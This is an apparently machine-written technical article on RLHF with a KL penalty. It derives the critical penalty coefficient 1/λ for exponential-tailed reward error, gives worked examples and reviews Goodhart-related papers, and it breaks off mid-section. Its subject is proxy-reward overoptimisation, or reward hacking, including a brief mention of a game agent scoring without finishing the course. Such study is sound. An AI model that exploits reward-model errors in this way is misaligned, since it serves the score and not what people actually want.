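# Exponential-tailed reward error and the critical KL penalty coefficient

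## What is being optimised, and what is an exponential tail?

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a model that already writes fluent text, train a second model to predict people's judgements of its outputs, and then adjust the first model so that its outputs score well on the second. Because the scores reflect what people want only imperfectly, developers also penalise the first model for drifting from its starting point. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

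How well the KL penalty works depends on how common very large scoring errors are. The error has an exponential tail if the chance of an error larger than x shrinks like exp(−λx) for some positive λ. In that case, the training problem has a best solution when the penalty coefficient β is above 1/λ. Below 1/λ there is no best solution, because every candidate can be improved on. The threshold β_c = 1/λ is called the critical KL penalty coefficient.

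### The objective

A policy is a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The base policy is the model before reward training. Each output has a proxy reward U, the score that training pushes up, and a true utility V, what people really want from it. The difference is the error X, so that

U = V + X.

Training only has access to U. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) attributes the error to insufficient data and human biases, among other causes, and describes an older case in which an agent learned to score highly in a racing videogame without finishing the course. Errors in this direction, where the score is far above the true value, are the ones that matter here.

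The quantity that training maximises over policies π, starting from a base policy π₀, is

E[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y)/π₀(y) ).

E[U] is the average reward of the policy's outputs, and the sum runs over all outputs y. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the trained policy's probability to the base policy's, taken over the trained policy's outputs. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

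Suppose the base policy gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1. A trained policy that gives each half the time has a KL divergence of 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1), which is −0.294 + 0.805, or about 0.51 nats. A policy that always answers B has a divergence of ln 10, about 2.30 nats, while one that always answers A has only 0.105. The divergence is therefore small when the trained policy drops a rare answer and large when it makes that answer the usual one. It is infinite if the trained policy ever gives an answer that the base policy never gives. The blog post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* likewise notes that the penalty heavily penalises actions the base policy never takes, but does not force the trained policy to keep everything the base policy does.

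Now let B earn a reward of 1 and A a reward of 0, and write q for the trained probability of B. The objective is q − β·KL, and setting its derivative to zero gives

q/(1−q) = (0.1/0.9)·exp(1/β).

Under the penalty, the best policy multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(1/β). At β = 10 the best q is 0.109, barely above the base policy's 0.1. At β = 1 it is 0.232, and at β = 0.1 it is 0.9996. As β shrinks, the best policy therefore moves from near the base policy to putting nearly all its probability on whatever scores highest. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the case with no penalty, where the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output if there is only one.

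Nothing goes wrong in this example at any positive β, because no reward exceeds 1. Problems can arise only when rewards are unbounded, and whether they do depends on how quickly higher rewards become rare.

### Tails

The tail function F̄(x) = P(X > x) is the probability that an output drawn from the base policy has an error X greater than x. Every statement about tails below refers to the distribution of X under the base policy.

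Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0, exp(tx)·F̄(x) goes to infinity as x grows. This means its tail eventually exceeds any decaying exponential. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, whose tail falls like a power of x.

An error distribution has an exponential tail if −ln F̄(x)/x tends to a positive, finite limit λ, called the tail rate, as x grows. In the simplest case, F̄(x) = exp(−λx) for x ≥ 0, and the average error is 1/λ. Exponential tails are not heavy, because exp(tx)·F̄(x) tends to zero as x grows for any positive t less than λ.

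The table compares an exponential distribution with λ = 1, a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a Pareto distribution with F̄(x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1.

| Distribution of X | P(X > 5) | P(X > 10) | P(X > 20) | P(X > 11), given X > 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 0.000025 |
| Exponential | 0.0067 | 0.000045 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.37 |
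| Pareto | 0.0080 | 0.0010 | 0.000125 | 0.75 |

At 5 the exponential and the Pareto are nearly the same. At 20 they differ by a factor of about sixty thousand.

The last column separates the three kinds best. For the Gaussian, each further unit is much rarer than the one before; the blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the example that, among values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach 5. For the Pareto, each further unit comes more easily than the last. For the exponential the figure is always exp(−λ), here 0.37, whether one starts from 10 or from 1,000:

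P(X > x + 1, given X > x) = exp(−λ(x+1))/exp(−λx) = exp(−λ).

Statisticians call this the memoryless property. It implies that, for any threshold x, errors of at least x have a mean of x + 1/λ, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) point out in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*.

A policy can reproduce the base policy but keep only outputs with error above a threshold t. Each remaining output becomes more probable by the same factor, 1/F̄(t), so the KL divergence from the base policy is −ln F̄(t), which equals λt for an exponential tail. Raising the threshold by one unit then raises the average error by one unit and the KL divergence by λ nats, for which the objective deducts βλ, whatever the value of t. With the Gaussian in the table, raising the threshold by one unit adds roughly t nats, so for any positive β, further increases eventually stop being worthwhile. With the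 Pareto, it adds about 3/t nats, which falls towards zero as t grows. Only with the exponential is the added KL divergence constant, so only there does it matter whether β is above or below a fixed value, 1/λ.

A standard tool registers the same difference. The moment-generating function of X is M(θ) = E[exp(θX)], the average of exp(θX) over the base policy's outputs. For the exponential,

M(θ) = ∫ exp(θx)·λexp(−λx) dx = λ/(λ − θ) when θ < λ,

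and M(θ) is infinite from θ = λ onwards. With λ = 1 it is 2 at θ = 0.5, 10 at θ = 0.9 and 100 at θ = 0.99. The Gaussian's is exp(θ²/2), finite for every θ, and the Pareto's is infinite for every positive θ. The best policy under a KL penalty, the tilted policy, multiplies each output's base probability by exp(U/β), just as the odds of answer B grew by exp(1/β), and this is how β comes up against the tail of the reward.

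### Between the published results

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence, but true utility no higher than the base policy's. They also prove that if error and utility are light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true utility grows without bound as β goes to zero. The second theorem assumes that an optimal policy exists at every positive β, but with exponential error none exists once β is below 1/λ.

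The same gap appears in a simpler model of optimisation, which selects outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a high threshold. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical follow-up to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, gives exact conditions for both outcomes when V and X are independent. As the threshold rises, the gain in true utility from selection tends to zero if V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X and X is subexponential, meaning that the chance of two independent errors summing to more than x approaches twice the chance of a single error exceeding x as x grows. True utility instead increases without limit, for any unbounded V with a finite mean, if F̄(x+1)/F̄(x) tends to zero.

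The exponential distribution meets neither condition. The sum of two independent exponential errors exceeds x with probability (1 + λx)·exp(−λx), which is 1 + λx times the probability that one error exceeds x. This ratio grows without limit instead of approaching two. F̄(x+1)/F̄(x) equals exp(−λ) for every x, so it does not approach zero.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* places the boundary between the two regimes exactly at exponential tails. To see why, suppose V and X are independent and both exponential with rate λ. The probability density of a pair (v, x) is then proportional to exp(−λ(v + x)), which depends only on the sum. Given that U = V + X = 20, an even split between utility and error is therefore exactly as likely as 19 of one and 1 of the other. With Gaussian tails the even split would be more likely, and with heavy tails the lopsided splits would be.

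El-Mhamdi and Hoang study exponential error in a model where the true goal is spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the measure adds an independent exponential discrepancy, and selection keeps the top fraction of candidates by that measure. Past a certain strictness, the average goal among the selected candidates stays constant, and the correlation between measure and goal is zero. They call this a weak Goodhart effect because further selection is useless but not harmful. Their model has no KL penalty, so it has no β and no critical value.

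### Which tail the reward inherits

The objective contains U, so whether an optimum exists depends on the tail of U. By default, both tails of V are lighter than any exponential, as when V is bounded or Gaussian. U then has the same tail rate λ as X.

For independent V and X this takes one line. If X is exactly exponential, then given V = v the chance that U exceeds x is exp(−λ(x − v)) when x is above v, and 1 otherwise. Averaging over V, and letting x grow, gives

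P(U > x) ≈ E[exp(λV)]·exp(−λx).

Utility changes the constant in front of the exponential tail but not its decay rate. If the utility V is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and λ = 1, the constant is exp(1/2), about 1.65.

Independence is convenient here but not necessary. For U to exceed a large x, either X must exceed nearly all of x or V must exceed some fixed share of it, and the second event is negligibly rare compared with the first. Conversely, a very large X gives a very large U unless V is also hugely negative, which the assumption about V makes too rare to matter. If the outputs with the largest errors were reliably the most harmful, this last step could fail, and the threshold would then depend on the tail rate of U rather than X.

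Conclusions about how much true utility V training produces depend heavily on the assumption that V and the error are independent. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* concedes that this assumption does not hold in practice, because more complicated plans probably have larger effects and are also harder to evaluate, so utility and error should vary together. A commenter on that post made a stronger objection. A proxy is usually chosen because it tracks the goal in ordinary conditions, and outside those conditions the relation can vanish or reverse. For example, smiling faces are evidence of happy people until there are more artificial faces than people. Errors of this kind do not resemble random noise added to V.

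The assumption that error has the heavier tail is also a judgement. In the discussion under *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the argument for it was that reinforcement learning agents that exploit flaws in their reward often reach very high reward values. A commenter who disagreed expected utility and error both to be extremely heavy-tailed, to about the same degree. The assumption is suitable for isolating the effect of error, but it would be wrong for a task whose true payoffs can be extreme, such as trading stocks.

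### Notation

Below, λ is the tail rate, β the penalty coefficient, and θ = 1/β the tilt strength. Other papers use these symbols differently. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, uses the same objective and the same β but writes λ for 1/β, which is θ here. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) multiplies the KL divergence by 1/β, so a large β there means a weak penalty. Other authors use λ for the penalty coefficient itself. In their main text, Kwa and colleagues use β as it is used here, but in their proofs λ is a Lagrange multiplier that corresponds to β in one proof and to 1/β in another. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use λ for the tail rate, but their β is the exponent of a power law, and their M, G and ξ correspond to U, V and X here.

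## For which penalty coefficients does an optimal policy exist?

The tilted policy is optimal under a KL penalty only if the weights that define it have a finite sum, and the critical value 1/λ comes from that condition. The proof uses the fact that KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

That fact comes from the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1, in which the two sides are equal only at t = 1. For any distributions p and q,

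−KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln( q(y)/p(y) ) ≤ Σ p(y)·( q(y)/p(y) − 1 ) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.

### Deriving the optimum

The partition function is the base policy's average of exp(θU), where θ = 1/β:

Z(θ) = Σ π₀(y) exp(θU(y)).

If Z(θ) is finite, dividing each weight by it gives probabilities that sum to one. These make up the tilted policy,

π_θ(y) = π₀(y) exp(θU(y)) / Z(θ).

Now take any policy π and compare it with π_θ. From the definition,

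ln( π(y)/π_θ(y) ) = ln( π(y)/π₀(y) ) − θU(y) + ln Z(θ).

Averaging both sides over the outputs of π turns the two log-ratios into KL divergences:

KL(π‖π_θ) = KL(π‖π₀) − θE[U] + ln Z(θ).

Multiplying by β, using βθ = 1 and rearranging gives

E[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀) = β ln Z(1/β) − β·KL(π‖π_θ).

The left side is the training objective. On the right, the first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero for the tilted policy and negative for all others. The tilted policy is therefore the only optimum, and it achieves an objective value of β ln Z(1/β). Every other policy falls short by β times its KL divergence from the tilted policy, a gap that *How to post-train on a surrogate* calls the regret.

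We can check this on the example with answers A and B. At β = 1, Z is 0.9 + 0.1·e = 1.172, so the best value is ln 1.172 = 0.16. A policy that always gives answer B earns a reward of 1 and incurs a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −1.30. Its KL divergence from the tilted policy, which gives B with probability 0.232, is −ln 0.232 = 1.46. Subtracting this from the best value gives 0.16 − 1.46 = −1.30, the same total.

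This argument is much older than language models. Dymetman traces the exponential form through statistical physics and control theory, and says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. He also states that the base policy's average of exp(U/β) must be finite for the argument to work. This is always true if there are finitely many outputs or if the reward has an upper limit.

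Dymetman compares only policies with a finite average reward and a finite KL divergence, since otherwise the objective could be infinity minus infinity. This restriction does not hide a better policy with finite KL divergence. Applying the identity to the reward capped at some level c, and then raising c, shows that

E[U] ≤ β·KL(π‖π₀) + β ln Z(1/β)

for every policy, so when Z is finite a finite KL divergence rules out an infinite average reward. For bounded rewards, *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) also covers policies with infinite KL divergence, whose objective is simply minus infinity.

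### The critical value for an exponential reward

Suppose first that the reward is pure error, U = X, and that X is exponential with rate λ. Z(θ) is then the moment-generating function of X, which equals λ/(λ − θ) when θ is below λ and is infinite otherwise. For θ below λ, the tilted reward has density

exp(θx)·λexp(−λx) ÷ λ/(λ − θ) = (λ − θ)·exp(−(λ − θ)x),

which is again exponential, with the lower rate λ − θ. Tilting leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged and stretches it to the right.

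For example, with λ = 1 and β = 2, θ and the tilted rate are both 0.5. The average reward rises from 1 to 2, at a KL divergence of 0.307 nats. The objective is 2 − 2 × 0.307 = 1.386, which matches β ln Z = 2 ln 2, compared with 1 for the base policy. Tilting further, to a rate of 0.25, would double the average reward to 4 but raise the KL divergence to 1.614 nats, and the objective would fall to 0.77.

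An infinite Z shows that the formula fails. It does not yet show that there is no optimum, since a policy of some other form might be best. To rule this out, discard every output with reward above t, and tilt what remains. Let Z_t be the average of exp(θU) counting only outputs with reward at most t. The log-ratio of this truncated policy to the base policy is θU − ln Z_t, so its KL divergence is θE[U] − ln Z_t and its objective is

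E[U] − β·(θE[U] − ln Z_t) = β ln Z_t.

As t grows, Z_t approaches Z, so if Z is infinite, the truncated policy's objective grows without bound. No policy with finite KL divergence can have an infinite objective, because under an exponential tail Z is finite for some weaker tilt, and the inequality above then bounds the policy's average reward. So for every policy, some truncated policy with a large enough t has a higher objective. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, Z_t is exp(t) − 1, and the objective is about 10 at t = 20 and about 100 at t = 200.

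An optimal policy thus exists exactly when Z(1/β) is finite. For the exponential, that means 1/β < λ, and so

β_c = 1/λ.

At β = 1/λ itself the exponential has no optimum, though some other distributions with the same tail rate do.

Adding true utility does not change this threshold when U has the same tail rate as X. For example, if V is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, Z equals exp(θ²/2)·λ/(λ − θ) for θ < λ and is still infinite at θ = λ.

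### Only the far right tail matters

Z depends on the base policy only through the distribution of rewards, because outputs with equal reward receive equal weight. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) use this to write Z as the moment-generating function of the reward, evaluated at 1/β, when that value is finite.

For any level t, outputs with reward at most t contribute at most exp(θt) to Z, however their rewards are distributed. Z can therefore be infinite only because of the outputs above t, whether t is 10 or 10 million. With λ = 1, about 99.995% of outputs have rewards below 10, and rearranging all of those rewards below that level would not change β_c.

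The same reasoning extends to any reward with tail rate λ, whatever its exact distribution. For every x, Z(θ) is at least exp(θx)·P(U > x). If θ is above λ, this product grows without limit, so Z is infinite. If θ is below λ, pick a rate r between them. Far enough out, P(U > x) is below exp(−rx), and the contribution from beyond t,

exp(θt)·P(U > t) + ∫ θexp(θx)·P(U > x) dx, over x from t to infinity,

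is finite.

The left tail cannot make Z infinite, since exp(θU) is at most 1 when U is negative. For example, the Laplace distribution has density (λ/2)·exp(−λ|x|). Its right half contributes (λ/2)/(λ − θ) to Z and its left half contributes (λ/2)/(λ + θ), for a total of λ²/(λ² − θ²). Only the right half's contribution becomes infinite at θ = λ. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) uses the base model's own log-probability of an output as the reward. This reward can be very negative but never positive, so Z is at most 1 and there is no critical value.

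A gamma distribution with shape k and rate λ has density proportional to x^(k−1)·exp(−λx). Its partition function is (λ/(λ − θ))^k for θ < λ and infinite for θ ≥ λ, whatever the value of k. At k = 3 and λ = 1, a reward above 10 is 61 times as common as under the exponential distribution with the same rate, but β_c is 1 in both cases. The factor x^(k−1) changes how common large rewards are, but not the exponential rate at which their density eventually decays.

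A tiny share of outputs can therefore set the threshold for the whole distribution. Suppose all but one in a million outputs have Gaussian rewards with standard deviation 1, and the rest have exponential rewards with rate 0.5. Then β_c is 2. A sample of 10,000 outputs has a 99% chance of containing none with exponential rewards, in which case an optimal policy would seem to exist at every β. The tilted policy produces these outputs only about 5 times in a million at β = 2.5, yet because of them no optimal policy exists at β = 2.

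The definition of the tail rate assumes that −ln P(U > x)/x converges to a limit as x grows. Nakagawa's *Application of Tauberian Theorem to the Exponential Decay of the Tail Probability* constructs a tail for which it does not. In one version, the tail is exp(−x) times a factor that drops sharply at 1, 3, 11 and 2,059, and then at increasingly distant points. The measured rate is 1.69 at x = 11 but falls back to 1.004 just before 2,059. Nakagawa cites an older theorem for non-negative variables, which shows that the slowest decay determines where Z becomes infinite. The critical value here is therefore 1, although the rate measured at x = 11 would give 0.59. Nakagawa calls the example pathological, and most smooth distributions do not behave this way.

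### One coefficient for many prompts

A language model answers many prompts, each with its own base distribution over answers. The usual objective averages the reward and the KL divergence over prompts. If the policy can treat each prompt independently, we can optimize the objective separately for each one. Tomihari and Sato write the optimum this way, with one tilted policy and one partition function per prompt.

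The tail rate can then differ between prompts too. Large scoring errors might be less likely on a request for a proof that software can check than on a request for a persuasive essay. Suppose the error is exponential with λ = 2 on the first prompt and λ = 0.5 on the second, and ignore true utility. The critical penalty coefficients are 0.5 and 2, respectively. The table gives the average reward under the tilted policy and its KL divergence from the base policy in nats.

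| β | First prompt (λ = 2) | Second prompt (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.53, at 0.001 nats | 2.5, at 0.03 nats |
| 2.5 | 0.63, at 0.03 nats | 10, at 2.4 nats |
| 1 | 1.00, at 0.31 nats | no optimum |
| 0.4 | no optimum | no optimum |

At β = 1 the first prompt has an optimal policy, but the joint problem has none, because a policy can keep its answers to the first prompt fixed and raise the average objective without limit by changing its answers to the second. This is true for any positive weight on the second prompt. For a finite set of prompts, the shared β must exceed the largest 1/λ among them, which is 2 here.

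That requirement makes a shared coefficient a poor fit for most prompts. At β = 2.5, nearly all the movement away from the base policy happens on the prompt with the more error-prone reward, and the policy barely changes on the other.

With a large and varied prompt set the requirement can be severe. Suppose λ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. Every prompt has an exponential tail, but the tail averaged over prompts is

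∫ exp(−λx) dλ = (1 − exp(−x))/x, over λ from 0 to 1,

which falls like 1/x and is heavy. No single β is large enough for all such prompts. In a random sample of n of them the smallest λ is about 1/n, so β would have to exceed roughly n.

Matrenok and colleagues remove the differences by replacing each reward with its rank among the base policy's rewards for the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the original rewards are continuous, every prompt then has the same uniform reward distribution and the same partition function, β(exp(1/β) − 1), which is finite at every β. However, the new reward no longer shows how much better one output is than another.

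### What goes wrong when Z is infinite

When Z is infinite, the formula for the tilted policy still gives each output a weight, but the weights cannot be normalized into probabilities. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, a reward of x gets weight exp(2x)·exp(−x) = exp(x). Rewards between 11 and 12 would then be e times as likely as rewards between 10 and 11, and each later unit interval would be e times as likely as the one before it. No probability distribution can satisfy this, because the total would be infinite.

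Many derivations skip this point. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) derives the tilted policy "under any reward function". *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) makes the same claim for a related objective that replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness. The condition is stricter there because the partition function sums exp(U/α) over all outputs, where α is the size of the bonus, with no base probabilities to shrink the terms. If there are infinitely many outputs and all have reward zero, every term is 1 and the sum is infinite at every α. Both claims are correct when the number of outputs is finite, as it is for a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum output length.

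The omission is easy to miss because the partition function Z often cancels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred to the other. As Matrenok and colleagues explain, methods of this kind use only the difference in reward between two outputs, which equals β times the gap between their log-ratios to the base policy. Z appears in both log-ratios, so it cancels. Each pairwise equation therefore looks normal when β is below the critical value, although no single policy can satisfy all of them.

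Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They prove that the gain in average reward from optimal training equals β times the sum of the two KL divergences between the trained and base policies, one in each direction. They say the result imposes no restrictions on the reward distribution. The exponential example with λ = 1 and β = 2 agrees with the theorem. The divergences are 0.307 and 0.193, and twice their sum is 1, the gain in average reward. But the theorem assumes that the training problem has a solution, and in this example there is none for β below 1.

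Monteiro Paes and colleagues do assume a finite Z when they prove that their sample estimates of the gain converge. But the estimate of Z is finite even when Z is infinite, because it averages finitely many numbers. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the largest of n sampled errors is typically near ln n, so the largest value of exp(2X) is near n², and the estimate of Z is of order n and keeps growing with n. They used 10,000 samples for each prompt and varied β between 0.01 and 10. If a prompt's reward had an unbounded exponential tail with λ = 1, their procedure would still return a finite gain for every β below 1, where no optimal policy exists.

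## How do reward and KL divergence grow as the penalty nears the critical value?

When the error is exactly exponential, the optimal policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the base policy both grow without limit as β falls towards β_c. They grow roughly in proportion to 1/(β − β_c), so halving the distance to β_c about doubles both. The training objective also grows without limit, but only logarithmically.

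### The formulas

Suppose again that the reward is pure error, U = X, with tail rate λ = 1/β_c. Tilting lowers this rate to λ − θ, and

λ − θ = 1/β_c − 1/β = (β − β_c)/(ββ_c).

The average of an exponential distribution is one over its rate, and its standard deviation equals its average. So under the optimal policy

average reward = standard deviation of reward = ββ_c/(β − β_c).

The partition function λ/(λ − θ) equals β/(β − β_c), which makes ln Z equal to −ln(1 − β_c/β). The log-ratio of the tilted policy to the base policy is U/β − ln Z, and averaging it over the tilted policy's outputs gives

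KL = β_c/(β − β_c) + ln(1 − β_c/β).

The best value of the objective is β ln Z, or

objective = −β ln(1 − β_c/β).

Dymetman notes that the average reward under the tilted policy is the derivative of ln Z with respect to θ. Here ln Z is −ln(1 − θ/λ), and its derivative is 1/(λ − θ), the same average as before.

### Values for λ = 1

With λ = 1, the critical value is 1. The penalty column shows β times the KL divergence, the amount the objective deducts from the average reward.

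| β | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.006 | 0.06 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 1.39 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 1.65 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 7.6 | 8.36 | 2.64 |
| 1.01 | 101 | 95.4 | 96.34 | 4.66 |

In the row for β = 1.5, the tilted rate is 1 − 1/1.5 = 1/3, so the average reward is 3. The KL divergence is 2 − ln 3 = 0.901, so the penalty is 1.5 × 0.901 = 1.352 and the objective is 3 − 1.352 = 1.648. This matches the formula for the objective, which gives 1.5 × ln 3 = 1.648.

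The table also applies to other tail rates. The KL divergence depends only on β/β_c, and the other three columns are β_c times the values listed at the same ratio.

Between β = 10 and β = 2, a fivefold cut in the penalty coefficient less than doubles the average reward. Between 1.1 and 1.01, a cut of 8% multiplies it by nine. In general, lowering β by 1% raises the average reward by about β_c/(β − β_c) percent, which is 1% at β = 2, 10% at β = 1.1 and 100% at β = 1.01. (The last figure is only a local rate, since a full 1% cut from 1.01 would overshoot the critical value.)

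The standard deviation of the error also grows along with its average. At β = 1.1, about 37% of the tilted policy's outputs have an error above 11, compared with about 17 in a million of the base policy's. About 9% still have an error below 1, which is typical of the base policy.

If the reward also includes an independent true utility whose tail is lighter than exponential, the average utility adds to the average reward but stays finite at β_c, while the average error diverges.

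### Why the objective grows so slowly

The penalty offsets most of the extra reward. At β = 10, the optimal policy's average reward is 0.11 higher than the base policy's, and the penalty is 0.06, or 52% of that gain. The share rises to 61% at β = 2, 84% at β = 1.1 and 96% at β = 1.01. The rest of the gain is the improvement in the objective, which grows as β falls but makes up a smaller share of it.

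The slope of the objective shows how the two growth rates fit together. Differentiating β ln Z(1/β) with respect to β gives

ln Z − E[U]/β = −KL.

When β falls by a small amount, the maximum objective rises by that amount times the current KL divergence. The average reward rises much faster, but the larger penalty term, β times the KL divergence, offsets nearly all of that increase. Because the KL divergence grows like 1/(β − β_c), the objective grows only like the logarithm of 1/(β − β_c). Going from β = 1.02 to β = 1.01 raises the average reward from 51 to 101 and the KL divergence from 46 to 95 nats, while the objective rises from 4.01 to 4.66.

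The objective grows much more slowly than the average error as β nears the critical value, so monitoring the objective alone would reveal little of the change. When the objective reaches 10, ten times the base policy's value, β is within about 0.00005 of the critical value and the average error is about 22,000.

The KL divergence gives a much clearer signal. Dymetman proves that, among all policies with the same average reward, the tilted policy has the smallest KL divergence from the base policy. So with λ = 1, no policy can reach an average reward of 11 with a KL divergence below 7.6 nats. With heavy-tailed error, the KL divergence can stay near zero even at high reward, though Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely send both average reward and KL divergence to infinity. With exponential error, both go to infinity for the optimal policies as β approaches β_c.

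### The gain as two KL divergences

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive their formula for the reward gain by averaging the log-ratio U/β − ln Z twice. Averaging it over the tilted policy's outputs gives

KL(π_θ‖π₀) = E_θ[U]/β − ln Z,

where E_θ is the average under the tilted policy. Averaging the same log-ratio over the base policy's outputs, and reversing the sign, gives

KL(π₀‖π_θ) = ln Z − E₀[U]/β,

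where E₀ is the average under the base policy. Adding the two lines removes ln Z, and multiplying by β leaves

E_θ[U] − E₀[U] = β·( KL(π_θ‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π_θ) ).

For exponential error, the second divergence is −ln(1 − β_c/β) − β_c/β. At β = 1.1 and λ = 1, it is 2.398 − 0.909 = 1.489 nats, and the first divergence is 7.602 nats. Their sum is 9.091 nats, and multiplying it by β gives 10, which matches the rise in average reward from 1 to 11.

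The first term of the identity, β·KL(π_θ‖π₀), is the penalty. Subtracting it from the gain leaves the second term, β·KL(π₀‖π_θ), which is therefore the improvement in the objective and equals 1.64 at β = 1.1. For exponential error, the first divergence grows like 1/(β − β_c) as β approaches β_c, while the second grows only logarithmically.

Cancelling ln Z is legitimate only if it is finite, which is why the identity, despite its stated generality, holds only above β_c.

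Similar identities predate this application. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Gibbs Algorithm with Symmetrized KL information* (2021) gives an exact formula of the same type for a learning algorithm that picks models at random, with weights that fall exponentially as training loss rises. The formula gives the expected gap between performance on training data and on new data in terms of a two-direction divergence, which measures how strongly the chosen model depends on the training data.

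Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that reward gain grows at most like the square root of the KL divergence when the reward's tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, and allows an additional term proportional to the KL divergence for gamma-like tails. With exponential error, this linear term dominates near β_c. For a Gaussian reward with standard deviation 1, the average reward rises only by 1/β, with no threshold. This gain is exactly √(2·KL), so the identity of Monteiro Paes and colleagues agrees with the square root in that case. Their claim that the identity disproves the earlier belief in square-root growth is therefore too strong.

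### Estimating the growth from base samples

Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gain equals the covariance, under the base policy, between the reward and the weight exp(U/β)/Z. They can therefore estimate the gain without the trained policy, by sampling outputs from the base policy and reweighting them. In their summarisation and safety experiments, fewer than a thousand samples per prompt were typically enough, though they report slower convergence at small penalties.

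With exponential error, the estimated average reward of the tilted policy would converge for any β above β_c, but near β_c this would take an impractical number of samples. The estimate is a weighted average of the sampled rewards, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. With λ = 1 and 10,000 samples, the largest reward is typically near 10, while the true average is 11 at β = 1.1 and 101 at β = 1.01.

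Comparing averages understates the shortfall. At β = 1.1, half of the tilted policy's average reward comes from outputs with rewards above about 18.5, which the base policy produces about once in 100 million draws. A set of 10,000 samples from the base policy would almost certainly contain none of them, and the estimate would look stable across repetitions because nearly every set would lack them.

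Actual training may also fall short of the optimum. In the same experiments, PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, gained much less reward at each KL divergence than the estimated optimum. The formulas above describe the optimal policy, so a training run that stops early could show modest reward at a β where the optimal policy's reward is very large.

### Other errors with the same tail rate

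For gamma-distributed error with shape k and rate λ, ln Z is k times that of the exponential. The average reward, the KL divergence and the objective all follow from ln Z and its derivative, and each is therefore k times larger:

average reward = k·ββ_c/(β − β_c).

When k is a whole number, a gamma-distributed error with shape k and rate λ is the sum of k independent exponential errors, as in a score that adds up three separately judged criteria. With k = 3, λ = 1 and β = 1.1, the average reward is 33, the KL divergence is 22.8 nats and the objective is 7.9. The standard deviation of the reward is about 19, only √k times its value at k = 1. The critical value β_c is still 1. For any k, the average reward is β/(β − β_c) times that of the base policy, or 11 times in this example.

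For Laplace-distributed error, which can be negative and averages zero under the base policy, the average under tilting is

1/(λ − θ) − 1/(λ + θ).

The second term comes from the left tail and stays close to 1/(2λ) near the threshold. With λ = 1, the average reward is 10.5 at β = 1.1 and 100.5 at β = 1.01, compared with 11 and 101 for the exponential.

The growth looks very different when only a few outputs have exponential error. An example is the earlier mixture of Gaussian rewards with one exponential reward in a million, for which β_c is 2.

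| β | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 2.01 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 2.001 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 0.25 |
| 2.0001 | 694 | 347 | 0.28 |

The policy behaves almost as if the reward were Gaussian until β falls to about 2.01. As β falls another half a percent, to 2.0001, the average reward grows more than a thousandfold, to 694, while the objective changes by 0.03. At β = 2.0001 only about 1.7% of outputs come from the rare group, but their average reward is about 40,000, so they account for nearly all of the overall average.

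A developer who lowered β in ordinary steps, from 2.5 to 2.2 to 1.9, would skip this range. At 2.2 the optimal policy's average reward and KL divergence would still look like those of a Gaussian reward, and at 1.9 no optimal policy would exist. The growth in the first table is gradual because the errors there are exponential across most outputs. When the exponential part is rare, reward and KL divergence stay near their Gaussian values until β is very close to the threshold.

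## What happens exactly at the critical value?

The tail rate λ sets the critical value of β at 1/λ, but whether an optimal policy exists there depends on the slower-varying factors that multiply the exponential in the tail. With some of these factors, the optimal policy's average reward diverges as β falls to 1/λ, while with others it rises to a finite limit and no optimal policy exists once β goes below 1/λ.

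Suppose that at large x the density of the reward under the base policy is close to a constant times

x^(−a)·exp(−λx).

As with the gamma distribution earlier, the power x^(−a) does not affect the tail rate λ, so β_c is 1/λ for every a. The exponential distribution has a = 0, and the gamma distribution with shape k has a = 1 − k. At β = β_c, the tilt strength θ equals λ, so tilting multiplies the density by exp(λx). This cancels the exponential factor and leaves only the power x^(−a).

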